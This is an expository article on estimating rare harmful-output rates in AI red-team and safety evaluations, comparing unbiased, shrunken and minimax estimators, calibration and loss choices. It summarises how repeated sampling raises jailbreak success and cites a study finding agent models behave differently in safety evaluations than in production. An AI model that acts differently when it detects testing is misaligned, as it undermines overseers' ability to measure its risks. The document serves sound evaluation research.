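# Shrunken versus unbiased estimates of rare harmful-output rates in AI safety evaluations

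## What a measured rate of harmful outputs estimates

A large language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers test how often a model's answers are harmful before they release it, and often afterwards. In a red-team test, people or other programs send the model prompts meant to draw out something it should refuse, such as a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. The evaluators divide the number of harmful outputs, k, by the number of trials, n. Researchers usually call this fraction the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found this measure in 66 of them.

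AI companies often publish the complement of the harmful-output rate, a pass rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. Several of its child-safety scores for earlier models, such as Claude Opus 5, are exactly 100%, meaning that the graders recorded no harmful responses. A neighbouring score is 99.90% plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, a range that extends past 100%. The conclusions these scores support depend first on what the fraction is meant to estimate, and even a score of 100% does not prove that harm is impossible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses fixed test sets alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. The same arithmetic applies to any of these methods when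 the result is a count.

### Trials, prompts and judges

In each trial, a model samples an output in response to a prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, gives a verdict on it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formalize this process with tools from the social sciences. In their account, a measured success rate estimates a population quantity that is defined only once someone specifies a distribution over harmful requests, a criterion for success, and the conditions under which the attack runs. The judge's verdicts stand in for that criterion and sometimes match it poorly.

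The harm rate, p, is the probability that the judge labels a trial's output harmful when its prompt is drawn from a stated distribution. It is defined only relative to that distribution. When Anthropic sent single-message harmful requests to Fable 5.1 through the programming interface, with no other instructions, the harmless response rate was 94.67%. On the consumer site claude.ai, where the model first receives a system prompt (standing instructions, some of them about safety), it was 99.53%. The corresponding harm rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, which differ by a factor of about eleven. Both can be correct because the same model weights received different inputs.

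The measured rate can also depend heavily on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B, one classifier labeled 1.9% harmful and another 7.7%, while a human annotator following a written guideline labeled 5.0% harmful.

### One prompt, the average prompt, the whole deployment

Each prompt has its own harm rate, the share of outputs that would be harmful if one sent that prompt repeatedly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. It is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a refusal). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always picking the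 most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached only 63.9% with random sampling.

The average of the per-prompt rates over the stated distribution is p, which k/n estimates when each trial uses a fresh prompt. A developer about to serve millions of people may care more about the chance of at least one harmful output in N uses, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. If each use draws a fresh prompt from the same distribution as the test, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63% after 1,000 uses and about 99.995% after 10,000.

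The chance of at least one harmful output is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues correctly say in a footnote that a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. But the formula beside it equates this average with the chance of at least one harmful output a day, which is about 63%.

The average p is enough to answer the deployment question for fresh prompts, but not when someone can try the same request repeatedly. For example, two models can both have p = 0.001, one because every prompt has a rate of 0.001 and the other because one prompt in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. A thousand attempts per request will break about 63% of requests on the first model and 0.1% on the second. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is called ASR@N,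 for attack success rate at N.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that mix ASR@N, the rate of at least one success in N attempts, with the single-attempt rate. One paper reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but it allowed its own attack 392 outputs per request and the older attack only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful output on each attempt has about a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. In their own experiment on Llama 2 models, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, while the rate over 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

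### Three hundred trials of a model that fails once in a thousand

Suppose a model's true harm rate p is 0.001, or 0.1%. An evaluator runs n = 300 independent trials, each with a fresh prompt, and a judge labels every output correctly. The number of harmful outputs then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k harmful outputs is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials.

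One output from a randomly drawn prompt is harmful with probability p, however much the risk varies between prompts. That variation would matter if prompts were reused. Thirty prompts sampled ten times each also make 300 outputs, but if all the harm comes from rare prompts that always produce harmful outputs, the repeats add no information and the test is only as informative as thirty trials.

With fresh prompts, the possible results are these:

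| Harmful outputs found | Raw rate (k/n) | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 3.3% |
| 3 or more | 1% or more | 0.4% |

The raw rate is unbiased, which means only that its average across all possible test results, weighted by how often each occurs, is the true rate of 0.1%. No single test of 300 trials can return 0.1%, because the possible rates are multiples of a third of a percent. About three in four evaluators would report zero, and the rest would report a rate more than three times too high. So an unbiased estimate of a rare harm usually understates it. For this model, that is true of any test with fewer than 693 trials, because such a test is more likely to find no harmful outputs than to find any.

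Jones and colleagues use "unbiased" differently. They check two forecasting methods, one of which underestimates the true value 34% of the time and the other 72%, and comment that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. That is median-unbiasedness, a separate property that k/n does not have here.

### Why k/n is the best unbiased estimate

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average over many repeated tests minus the true value. The estimate k/300, where k is the number of harmful outputs among 300, has zero bias. If the true rate is 0.1% and an evaluator cautiously adds one imaginary harmful output, the reported rate (k + 1)/300 averages 0.43%, a bias of 0.33 percentage points.

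Variance measures how much an estimate scatters around its own average. For the raw rate, it is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.033 squared percentage points in the running example. Its square root is 0.18 percentage points, nearly twice the harm rate.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and it equals the bias squared plus the variance. The raw rate is unbiased, so its MSE is just its variance, 0.033. The cautious evaluator's estimate has an MSE of 0.111 + 0.033 = 0.144, so this particular bias makes the estimate less accurate on average.

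The estimate k/n is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator (MVUE) of p, meaning that it has the least variance of any unbiased estimate at every true value of p. For example, an estimate based on only the first 150 of the 300 trials is also unbiased, but its variance is twice as large.

The Rao-Blackwell theorem shows how to improve the lazy estimate, which uses only the first 150 of the 300 trials. Because the trials are independent and alike, the order of the k harmful outputs carries no information about p, so we can average the lazy estimate over every possible order. On average, half of the k harmful outputs fall in the first 150 trials, so the averaged estimate is k/2 divided by 150, or k/300. This averaging never changes the bias and never raises the variance. By the Lehmann-Scheffé theorem, averaging any other unbiased estimate this way also gives k/300, because only one formula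 based on k alone is unbiased at every possible p.

This is a strong guarantee, but it ranks k/n against unbiased rivals only.

### Shrunken estimates and calibration

A shrunken estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate and a reference value, such as the average rate over earlier models. The reference value is called the prior mean, and the number of trials it counts as is called the prior strength. Suppose earlier models averaged 0.2%, and the evaluator counts that average as 100 trials. Those 100 trials contribute 0.2 of a harmful output, so if 300 real trials produce none, the shrunken estimate is (0 + 0.2)/(300 + 100), or 0.05%, while the raw rate is zero.

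Over repeated tests of the running example's model, this estimate averages 0.125%, with a bias of 0.025 points. It varies less than the raw rate, so it can be closer to the true rate despite its bias, under conditions that can be derived exactly. The formula also pulls estimates for dangerous models toward the prior. If the true rate were 1%, the estimate would average 0.8%, and a stronger prior would lower that average further.

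A set of estimates is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same estimate, the true rates average to that estimate. If forty models are each estimated at 0.2%, some may have true rates of 0.05% and others 0.5%, but the forty true rates should average 0.2%. Raw rates can be unbiased and still badly calibrated, because a raw rate of zero is calibrated only if every model that receives it has a true rate of zero.

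### The other meaning of "bias"

In everyday speech, a test is biased when its prompts misrepresent the use of interest, and in AI testing this is often a larger worry than statistical bias. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts written for an earlier study as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so a high success rate on those prompts is poor evidence of harm.

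The failure rate measured in an evaluation can be lower or higher than the rate in deployment. Jones and colleagues warn that queries in deployment may provoke more failures than queries in a test. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models working as agents all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. A raw rate from such an evaluation would overstate the failures in real use, and running a hundred times as many trials would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

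No formula that uses only the number of harmful outputs, k, and the number of trials, n, can remove the bias that arises when test prompts differ from real use. Zero harmful outputs in 300 trials gives k = 0 and n = 300 whether the prompts came from real traffic or were invented for the test. Shrinkage does not help either, unless the prior mean is based on information about real use from outside the test.

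A judge's mistakes cause a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues write the average measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true share of harmful outputs, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. If the true rate is 0.1%, as in the running example, and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate averages about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Because nearly all outputs are harmless when harm is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Correcting the estimate requires separate evidence about how often the judge errs.

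Suppose, though, that the prompts are representative and the judge is sound. The evaluator has k and n, and perhaps results from earlier models or related kinds of harm, and must choose a single estimate to report. The raw rate is correct on average over repeated evaluations but too low in most of them. A shrunken rate is biased but may be closer to the true rate in this evaluation. The better choice probably depends on how rare the harm is, how good the prior is, and how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm.

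Theory and exact calculation can determine how the estimates compare when the true rate is assumed, and simulation can extend the results to pooled categories and imperfect judges. With real language models, experimenters can hold back some samples, or draw a very large number of them, and score each estimate against a known answer. Comparisons with deployed models again face the problem of unrepresentative prompts. Medicine and nuclear safety offer practical experience with shrunken rates in settings where important failures are also few.

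## Theory: when a biased estimate has the smaller squared error

An evaluator who shrinks the estimate chooses a prior mean μ and a prior strength m before the test, then reports (k + mμ)/(n + m). Statisticians often describe the same choice as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary harmful and harmless outputs, so m = a + b and μ = a/m.

### How wrong the prior mean can be

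A test finds np harmful outputs on average, so the shrunken estimate averages (np + mμ)/(n + m). Subtracting p leaves a bias of m(μ − p)/(n + m). The imaginary trials are the same in every repetition and add no scatter, so the variance is that of k alone, np(1 − p), divided by (n + m)². Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives

MSE = [np(1 − p) + m²(μ − p)²] / (n + m)²

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, derive the same formula for the success rates of AI agents' skills. The raw rate has an MSE of p(1 − p)/n. To find when the shrunken estimate does better, set its MSE below that, multiply both sides by (n + m)² and take np(1 − p) from each. This leaves m²(μ − p)² on the left and p(1 − p)(2m + m²/n) on the right, and dividing by m² gives the condition

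(p − μ)² < p(1 − p)(2/m + 1/n)

The left side is the squared distance between the prior mean and the true rate, so a prior mean 0.2 points too low counts the same as one 0.2 points too high. But the low one makes a model look safer than it is.

On the right, p(1 − p) is the variance of a single trial. For a rare harm it is nearly equal to p, so the allowed error in μ is small in absolute terms but can be several times p. When p is 0.1%, n is 300 and m is 200, shrinking still helps if the prior mean μ is anywhere from zero to 0.46%.

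Because of the term 2/m, a weak prior can be further from the true rate than a strong one and still give the shrunken estimate the lower MSE. When m is very large, the evaluator in effect ignores the data and reports μ, and only the term 1/n remains. This fixed guess still has the lower MSE if it differs from the true rate by less than one standard deviation of the raw rate. As the test gets longer, 1/n approaches zero but 2/m does not change, so a prior that satisfies (p − μ)² < 2p(1 − p)/m gives the lower MSE for any n, although the advantage shrinks as the two estimates converge.

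For any given prior mean μ, the prior strength that minimizes the MSE is m = p(1 − p)/(μ − p)². At that strength the MSE is p(1 − p)/(n + m), the same as for a raw rate from n + m real trials. Because the formula for m depends on p, which is unknown, an evaluator has to guess the strength or learn it from a group of related rates.

### Five estimates of the same harm rate

In the running example (p = 0.1%, n = 300), the raw rate's MSE is 0.033 squared percentage points, or 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ when rates are written as fractions. The table uses units of 10⁻⁶.

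| Estimate | Average reported rate | Squared bias | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, k/n | 0.10% | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Laplace, (k + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.43% | 10.9 | 3.29 | 14.2 |
| Jeffreys, (k + ½)/(n + 1) | 0.27% | 2.75 | 3.31 | 6.06 |
| Informed prior, Beta(0.5, 199.5) | 0.16% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Always zero | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates use default priors, meant for an analyst who knows nothing about the rate beforehand. Laplace's prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and counts as two trials, one of them harmful. Jeffreys's prior counts as one trial with half a harmful output. Both priors have a mean of 50%. The informed prior might come from earlier models that averaged one harmful output in 400 trials. Its mean is 0.25%, which is 2.5 times the true rate, and it counts as 200 trials.

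The default priors do badly because they pull a rate of one in a thousand toward one in two. By the formula for the best strength, a prior mean of one half should count here as 0.004 of a trial, so even these very weak priors, which add one or two trials, are far too strong. They barely reduce the variance and add a large upward bias.

Wu and colleagues show that after a single trial, the Laplace estimate has a lower MSE than the unbiased estimate for true rates between about 9% and 91%. This range narrows towards 14.6% to 85.4% as trials accumulate, and is almost there by 300 trials. The same algebra gives a limiting range of 9.2% to 90.8% for the Jeffreys estimate. The rates of rare harms are well below both ranges, so the unbiased estimate has the lower MSE for them.

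Much AI research uses these defaults sensibly, because the events it measures are not rare. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use four attempts per problem to estimate how often a model solves each problem in a training set. They use the Jeffreys estimate, which turns no successes in four attempts into a pass rate of 10%, and their method loses accuracy without it. A model that has failed a maths problem four times may well solve it a tenth of the time. The same formula would assign a 10% harm rate to any harmful request that the model had refused all four times.

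Wu and colleagues tested whether smoothing improves an agent's decisions about which of its skills to keep or repair. They ran the agent on 40 finance tasks with two different models. In their own software, it completed 28 tasks with smoothed rates under each model, compared with 15 and 18 with raw rates. In another group's software, it completed 21 with either kind of rate under one model, and 26 with smoothed rates compared with 23 with raw rates under the other. Lower squared error alone can't easily explain the larger gap in the first software, since many of the raw-rate runs stopped before producing a valid answer. In any case, success is about as common as failure on these tasks, and the theory favours a default prior under those conditions.

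### Always answering zero

The bottom row of the table is for an evaluator who reports zero without running any trials. This estimate has an MSE of p², which here is lower than the informed prior's and less than a third of the raw rate's, but nobody would defend it as a safety evaluation.

The "always zero" estimate has an MSE of p², while the unbiased estimate has an MSE of p(1 − p)/n, so "always zero" has the lower MSE whenever p < 1/(n + 1). With 300 trials, this holds for any true rate below 0.33%. The ratio of the first MSE to the second is np/(1 − p), which for a rare harm is approximately np, the expected number of harmful outputs in the test. Reporting zero without testing therefore has the lower MSE when the test would be expected to find fewer than about one harmful output. For a true rate of 0.1%, this is the case for tests of up to 998 trials.

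The raw rate has a larger MSE than a report of zero because of the tests with at least one harmful output. In the 74% of tests with none, the raw rate is also zero, so the two reports are identical. In the others, the raw rate is 0.33% or more, which overshoots the truth by at least 0.23 points, while a report of zero undershoots by 0.1. These tests are about a quarter of the total but account for nearly four fifths of the raw rate's MSE, and they are the ones a safety team most needs to hear about.

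MSE alone therefore cannot be the criterion for rare harms. A low MSE at a low true rate shows only that an estimate is close to the truth for safe models. An estimator that always returns zero can meet that standard, but it would also return zero for a model that produced harmful outputs half the time.

### A model worse than its predecessors

With the same informed prior, the shrunken estimate has the larger MSE if the new model's true harm rate is 2%, eight times the average of the models before it. The test should find about six harmful outputs in 300 trials. The raw rate averages 2%, with an MSE of 65.3. The shrunken estimate averages (6 + 0.5)/500, or 1.3%, which understates the true rate by about a third, and its MSE is 72.5.

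The prior greatly reduces the error when the new model resembles the old ones, but increases it when the new model does not. This is a problem because one main reason to test a new model is that it may differ from its predecessors. Solving the condition for p shows that this prior lowers the MSE for true rates between 0.035% and 1.77%. Below that range, it makes a very safe model look worse than it is. Above it, the errors grow quickly. At a true rate of 5%, the shrunken estimate averages 3.1% and has 2.6 times the MSE of the raw rate.

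The MSE barely reflects the understatement. When the true rate is 2%, the shrunken estimate is 35% too low on average, but its MSE is only 11% higher than the raw rate's because shrinking cuts the variance from 65.3 to 23.5. When the true rate is 1.5%, the shrunken estimate averages 1.0%, a third too low, yet its MSE is lower than the raw rate's (42.7 against 49.3). Shrinking is then the better choice by squared error, though a developer deciding whether to release the model might disagree with that choice.

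A weaker prior would have done much less harm. For a prior mean of 0.25% and a true rate of 2%, the strength that minimizes MSE is 64 trials, not 200. At that strength the shrunken estimate averages 1.7% and its MSE falls to 53.8, below the raw rate's, even though the prior mean is one-eighth of the true rate. The prior's excessive strength is therefore at least as much to blame as its mean. But an evaluator who has seen only the earlier models cannot directly know that 64 is the best strength for the next one.

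### Guarding against the worst case

Each of these estimates is better at some true rates and worse at others, and the evaluator does not know the true rate. Statisticians have proposed two standards that offer guarantees at every rate, but neither helps much with rare harms.

An estimate is admissible if no other estimate is at least as accurate at every true rate and more accurate at some. This rules out wasteful methods, such as using only half of the trials, but leaves many estimates to choose from. Hoff's *Minimax estimation* (2013) points out that every fixed weighted average of the raw rate and a constant strictly between 0 and 1 is admissible. The raw rate is admissible as well. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, notes that even a constant guess is admissible. An estimate that is always zero has no error when the true value is zero,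 while any estimate that depends on the data has some error in the setting they consider.

Harm counts need a slightly different argument, because the raw rate also has no error when p is zero. Any rival to "always zero" has a smallest count of harmful outputs at which its estimate is positive. As the true rate approaches zero, nearly all tests with at least that many harmful outputs have exactly that many. On those tests, the rival's estimate is a fixed positive number, which is further from a tiny true rate than zero is. Every rival is therefore worse than "always zero" at some very low rates, so "always zero" is admissible.

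The other standard looks at the true rate where an estimate performs worst. A minimax estimate has the smallest possible maximum MSE. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, looked for such estimates without the customary restriction to unbiased ones. For a binomial count the answer is

(k + √n/2) / (n + √n)

This is shrinkage toward one half with a prior strength of √n. Hoff explains it as a game in which the evaluator picks an estimate and an adversary picks the prior from which nature draws the true rate. The adversary prefers rates near one half, where the variance p(1 − p) is largest, so the evaluator shrinks toward one half. At a strength of exactly √n, the terms in p cancel out of the MSE formula, leaving 1/[4(1 + √n)²] whatever the true rate. An estimate that minimizes the average error under some prior and has the same error at every true rate must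 be minimax, because any rival with a smaller maximum error would also have a smaller average error under that prior.

With 300 trials, the minimax estimate has a constant MSE of 745, modestly lower than the raw rate's maximum of 833. But at the running example's true rate of 0.1%, its MSE is more than 220 times the raw rate's 3.33. The estimate adds 8.7 imaginary harmful outputs to the count, so an evaluator who finds none reports a rate of 2.7%. The minimax estimate is more accurate than the raw rate only for true rates between about 34% and 66%, and this range narrows as n grows, to between about 45% and 55% at 30,000 trials.

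Which estimator is minimax also depends on the measure of error. Hoff shows that k/n is minimax if each squared error is divided by p(1 − p). The guarantee under unweighted squared error is of little use for rare harms, because it protects against being a few points off on the failure rate of a model that fails half the time.

### Stein's result for several means

In one famous case, shrinking beats the usual estimate at every true value, without any prior information. Suppose someone measures d separate quantities once each, with normally distributed errors of the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) describes this as the best unbiased estimate, the maximum likelihood estimate and a minimax estimate. Statisticians had firmly conjectured that it was also admissible for any d, but in 1956 Charles Stein proved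 that it is admissible only when d is 1 or 2 (*A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, 2012). When d is 3 or more, some other estimate has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are.

In 1961, James and Stein gave an explicit shrinkage estimator. It multiplies each of d measurements by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/S, where σ² is the variance of each measurement and S is the sum of the squared measurements. This pulls the measurements strongly toward zero when S is small and barely changes them when S is large. For ten measurements with variance 1 of quantities whose true values are all zero, it cuts the expected total squared error from 10 to 2. The gain gets smaller as the true values move away from zero, but this total is never larger than it would be without shrinkage. Any other target also works if the analyst picks it before seeing the data.

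People call the result a paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. But the guarantee covers only the total error. Vassend and colleagues stress that for each single quantity there are true values at which shrinking does worse. They discuss a well-known example in which the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris predicted the season averages of 18 baseball players from each player's first 45 times at bat. Shrinking toward the group average of 0.265 gave better predictions overall. It also lowered the estimate for Roberto Clemente, who had started at 0.400, and Vassend and colleagues accept that the estimates for truly outstanding players suffer. In a safety test, shrinking would likewise worsen the estimate for a category of harm in which the model is unusually dangerous.

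Whether to shrink therefore depends partly on the purpose of the estimates. A team that wants the smallest total error across twenty categories of harm has a reason to pool their data. Stein's theorem does not justify pooling for a team that must decide whether the model gives too much help with biological weapons. Pooling might still help that team, but only if it has grounds to think the true rates are close together. In that case, pooling can reduce the errors of the individual estimates as well as the total error, as Vassend and colleagues show.

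### Poisson counts and binomial counts

The number of harmful outputs is a count, so the theorem about normally distributed measurements does not apply to it directly. The Poisson distribution is a closer model, since it describes how many times a rare event occurs across very many opportunities. In the running example, it gives a 74.1% chance of no harmful outputs, the same as the exact binomial calculation.

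In 1975 M. L. Clevenson and James Zidek proved a Stein-type result for Poisson counts. Their estimate multiplies each of d counts by Z/(Z + d − 1), where Z is the sum of the counts and d is at least two. When each squared error is divided by the true mean, this estimate has a smaller expected total error than the raw counts for every set of true means. *Multivariate Estimation of Poisson Parameters* (Stoltenberg and Hjort, 2019) credits J. C. M. Peng with showing, also in 1975, that a uniform improvement is possible under plain squared error for three or more counts.

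Clevenson and Zidek tried their formula on 36 small rates of oil-well discovery whose true values they knew. The total error fell from 39.26 to 14.33. Stoltenberg and Hjort point out that the shrunken estimates added up to only about 13, while the true means added up to 27 and the raw counts to 29. The formula pulls every estimate toward zero, so the errors accumulate in the total.

The same thing would happen with rare harms. If ten categories each have a true rate of 0.1% and are each tested 300 times, the expected count is 0.3 per category and 3 in all. By Clevenson and Zidek's measure, the raw counts have an error of 10 and the shrunken counts about 2.6. But reporting zero in every category would give an error of 3.0, so most of the improvement comes from reporting almost nothing. On average, the shrunken counts add up to 0.9 harmful outputs, when the expected total is 3.

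Stoltenberg and Hjort's remedy is to add a separate penalty for error in the total, with a weight c that the user chooses. The multiplier becomes (1 + c)Z/[(1 + c)Z + d − 1], which shrinks the estimates less as c rises. They prove that, under this new measure of error, it still improves on the raw counts whatever the true rates are. With c set to 5, the oil-well estimates would add up to about 24.

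No such theorem is possible, however, for a test with a fixed number of trials n, because a binomial count cannot exceed n and so has only finitely many possible values. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (Gutmann, 1982) shows that if an estimate is admissible for each of several independent problems of this kind, it remains admissible when the problems are combined. The raw rate is admissible for one harm category, so it is also admissible for any number of independent categories taken together.

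We can see why with just two categories of n trials each. Suppose another pair of estimates has a total squared error no larger than that of the raw rates for every pair of true rates.

- If both true rates are 0 or 1, the raw rates are exactly right. The rival has to match them whenever both counts are 0 or n.
- If one true rate is 0 or 1 and the other varies, only the varying category contributes error to the raw rates. This is a problem with a single category, where k/n is admissible, so the rival has to match the raw rates whenever either count is 0 or n.
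- That leaves results in which both counts lie strictly between 0 and n. For these, the raw rates are the Bayes estimates under a prior that weights each true rate by 1/[p(1 − p)]. Any different answer has a larger average error under that weighting, and so a larger error at some pair of true rates.

The rival must therefore be the raw rates themselves.

A uniform improvement exists for Poisson counts but not for binomial ones because the two distributions, though nearly identical for rare harms, differ at high rates. If every trial in every category were harmful, k/n would be exactly right and any estimate pulled toward zero would be wrong. No evaluator expects such a model, and a shrunken estimate can have the smaller total error across the whole range of rates that evaluators do expect. But that range is an assumption about the model, and the evaluator needs evidence for it from outside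 the formula.

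## Theory: unbiasedness, calibration and the cost of each kind of error

An evaluator who does have evidence about the likely range of harm rates can express it as a probability distribution for the true rate. This puts unbiasedness and calibration in the same form, as averages that run in opposite directions. An unbiased estimate satisfies

E[estimate | truth] = truth

and a calibrated estimate satisfies

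E[truth | estimate] = estimate

Here E means "the average of" and the bar means "given". The conditions mirror each other and are easy to confuse, but an estimate can satisfy both only if it is never wrong.

### A thousand harm categories

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 categories of harm with 300 trials each, and the true rates follow Beta(0.5, 199.5), the informed prior with a mean of 0.25% and a strength of 200 trials. If a category produces k harmful outputs, Bayes's rule gives its true rate the posterior distribution Beta(k + 0.5, 499.5 − k). The shrunken estimate is the mean of this distribution, (k + 0.5)/500.

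| Harmful outputs in 300 trials | Categories out of 1,000 | Raw rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 632 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 190 | 0.33% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 86 | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.67% | 1.1% |

The last column is also the shrunken estimate, so that estimate is calibrated. The raw rate is too low for the categories with no observed harmful outputs and too high for the others. The 632 categories with a raw rate of zero contain about a quarter of all the harm.

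When the categories are grouped by true rate instead, the raw rates are correct on average and the shrunken estimates are biased. In categories with a true rate of 1.1%, the tests find 3.3 harmful outputs on average, so the raw rates average 1.1% but the shrunken estimates average only 3.8/500, or 0.76%. This error is the same size as the raw rates' error when categories are grouped by raw rate. The shrunken estimate rises by an average of 0.6 percentage points for each extra point of true rate, and the average true rate rises by the same amount for each extra point of raw rate. In both cases the 0.6 is n/(n + m), or 300/500.

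The shrunken estimates are calibrated only if the prior is right. If the true rates actually followed Beta(0.5, 49.5), with a mean of 1%, the categories with 0, 1 and 5 harmful outputs would have true rates averaging 0.14%, 0.43% and 1.57%. Every shrunken estimate would then be 30% too low, and for five harmful outputs the raw rate of 1.67% would be much closer to the true average. The raw rate is unbiased whatever the distribution of true rates.

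Even with the right prior, the 1.1% estimate is calibrated only on average across the twelve categories that had five harmful outputs. It is not calibrated for a category that the evaluator has other reasons to think is unusually dangerous.

### Why no fallible estimate has both properties

Let X be the estimate and p the true rate, and consider the average of their product, E[Xp], over all categories and tests. Among cases with the same p, an unbiased X averages to p, so E[Xp] = E[p²]. Among cases with the same X, calibration makes p average to X, so E[Xp] = E[X²]. Therefore

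E[(X − p)²] = E[X²] − 2E[Xp] + E[p²] = 0

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if X equals p every time, apart from cases of zero probability.

Statisticians usually state this as a result about Bayes estimates, which minimize the average loss under a prior. With squared error, the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, which is calibrated by construction. *A Note on Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Blackwell, 1967) cites an earlier theorem that an unbiased Bayes estimate under squared error must have zero average loss, and extends it to other losses with a more general definition of unbiasedness. *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Mallows, 1988) shows that an unbiased and calibrated estimate must equal the true value if that value has a finite average or is never negative, as *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) recounts.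 Harm rates satisfy both requirements.

Improper priors seem to be an exception. Their total weight is infinite, so they are not probability distributions. One of them, the weighting 1/[p(1 − p)], makes k/n the Bayes estimate for counts strictly between 0 and n. We can approximate it with ordinary Beta(ε, ε) priors, which give the shrunken estimate (k + ε)/(n + 2ε). As ε approaches zero, this estimate approaches k/n, but the prior puts almost all its probability near 0 and 1. In the limit, every category is either never harmful or always harmful, and k/n is calibrated because it makes no errors. Consonni and Veronese prove more generally that when improper priors are treated as limits of ordinary ones, an estimate with both properties still equals the true value, provided that value has a finite average.

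A safety team therefore has to decide which property it needs. Unbiasedness is useful when someone will later combine many tests, because errors that average to zero tend to cancel. Someone who must act on a single result needs calibration, because they have to infer the true rate from that result.

### The best report under each loss

The posterior mean is the calibrated estimate, but it is not always the best number to report. The best number depends on the loss, a formula for the penalty for reporting x when the true rate is p. For each loss, the best report minimizes the average penalty over the posterior distribution. The table gives the best reports after 0 and after 5 harmful outputs in 300 trials, with the same prior as before.

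| Loss | Best report | After 0 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (x − p)² | Posterior mean | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Squared error in logarithms, (ln x − ln p)² | Posterior geometric mean | 0.028% | 1.0% |
| Itakura-Saito, p/x − ln(p/x) − 1 | Posterior mean | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Absolute error | Posterior median | 0.046% | 1.0% |
| Quantile loss, underestimates cost 19 times as much | Posterior 95th percentile | 0.38% | 2.0% |
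| Linex loss with steepness 400, favouring overestimates | (1/400) × ln E[exp(400p)] | 0.20% | 2.1% |

The choice of loss matters more when the test finds fewer harmful outputs. The reports differ by a factor of about two after five harmful outputs, but by nearly fourteen after none.

Squared error in logarithms treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally bad, which seems natural for rare harms, but it leads to the lowest report in the table. When no harmful outputs are observed, the posterior distribution includes many extremely low rates, and the logarithm gives them a lot of influence. An evaluator who minimized this loss would report 0.028% for categories that actually average 0.1%.

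### Itakura-Saito loss

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, scored estimates of probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, because the most common outputs would have dominated the score under squared error. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that financial econometricians regularly use the same loss, under the name QLIKE, to evaluate variance forecasts.

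The loss is asymmetric, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Even so, the best report is exactly the posterior mean, with no upward adjustment as a precaution. The derivative of the loss with respect to the report x is (x − p)/x², where p is the true rate. The weight 1/x² does not depend on p, so it factors out of the posterior average, and the average derivative is zero when x equals the posterior mean of p.

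Comparing errors as ratios shows the effect of the asymmetry. A loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor, such as squared error in logarithms, leads to the geometric mean, 0.028%. The extra penalty for underestimates raises the reported rate to 0.1%.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under mild conditions, the mean is always the best report if and only if the loss is a Bregman function:

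φ(p) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(p − x)

Here φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = −ln x gives Itakura-Saito loss.

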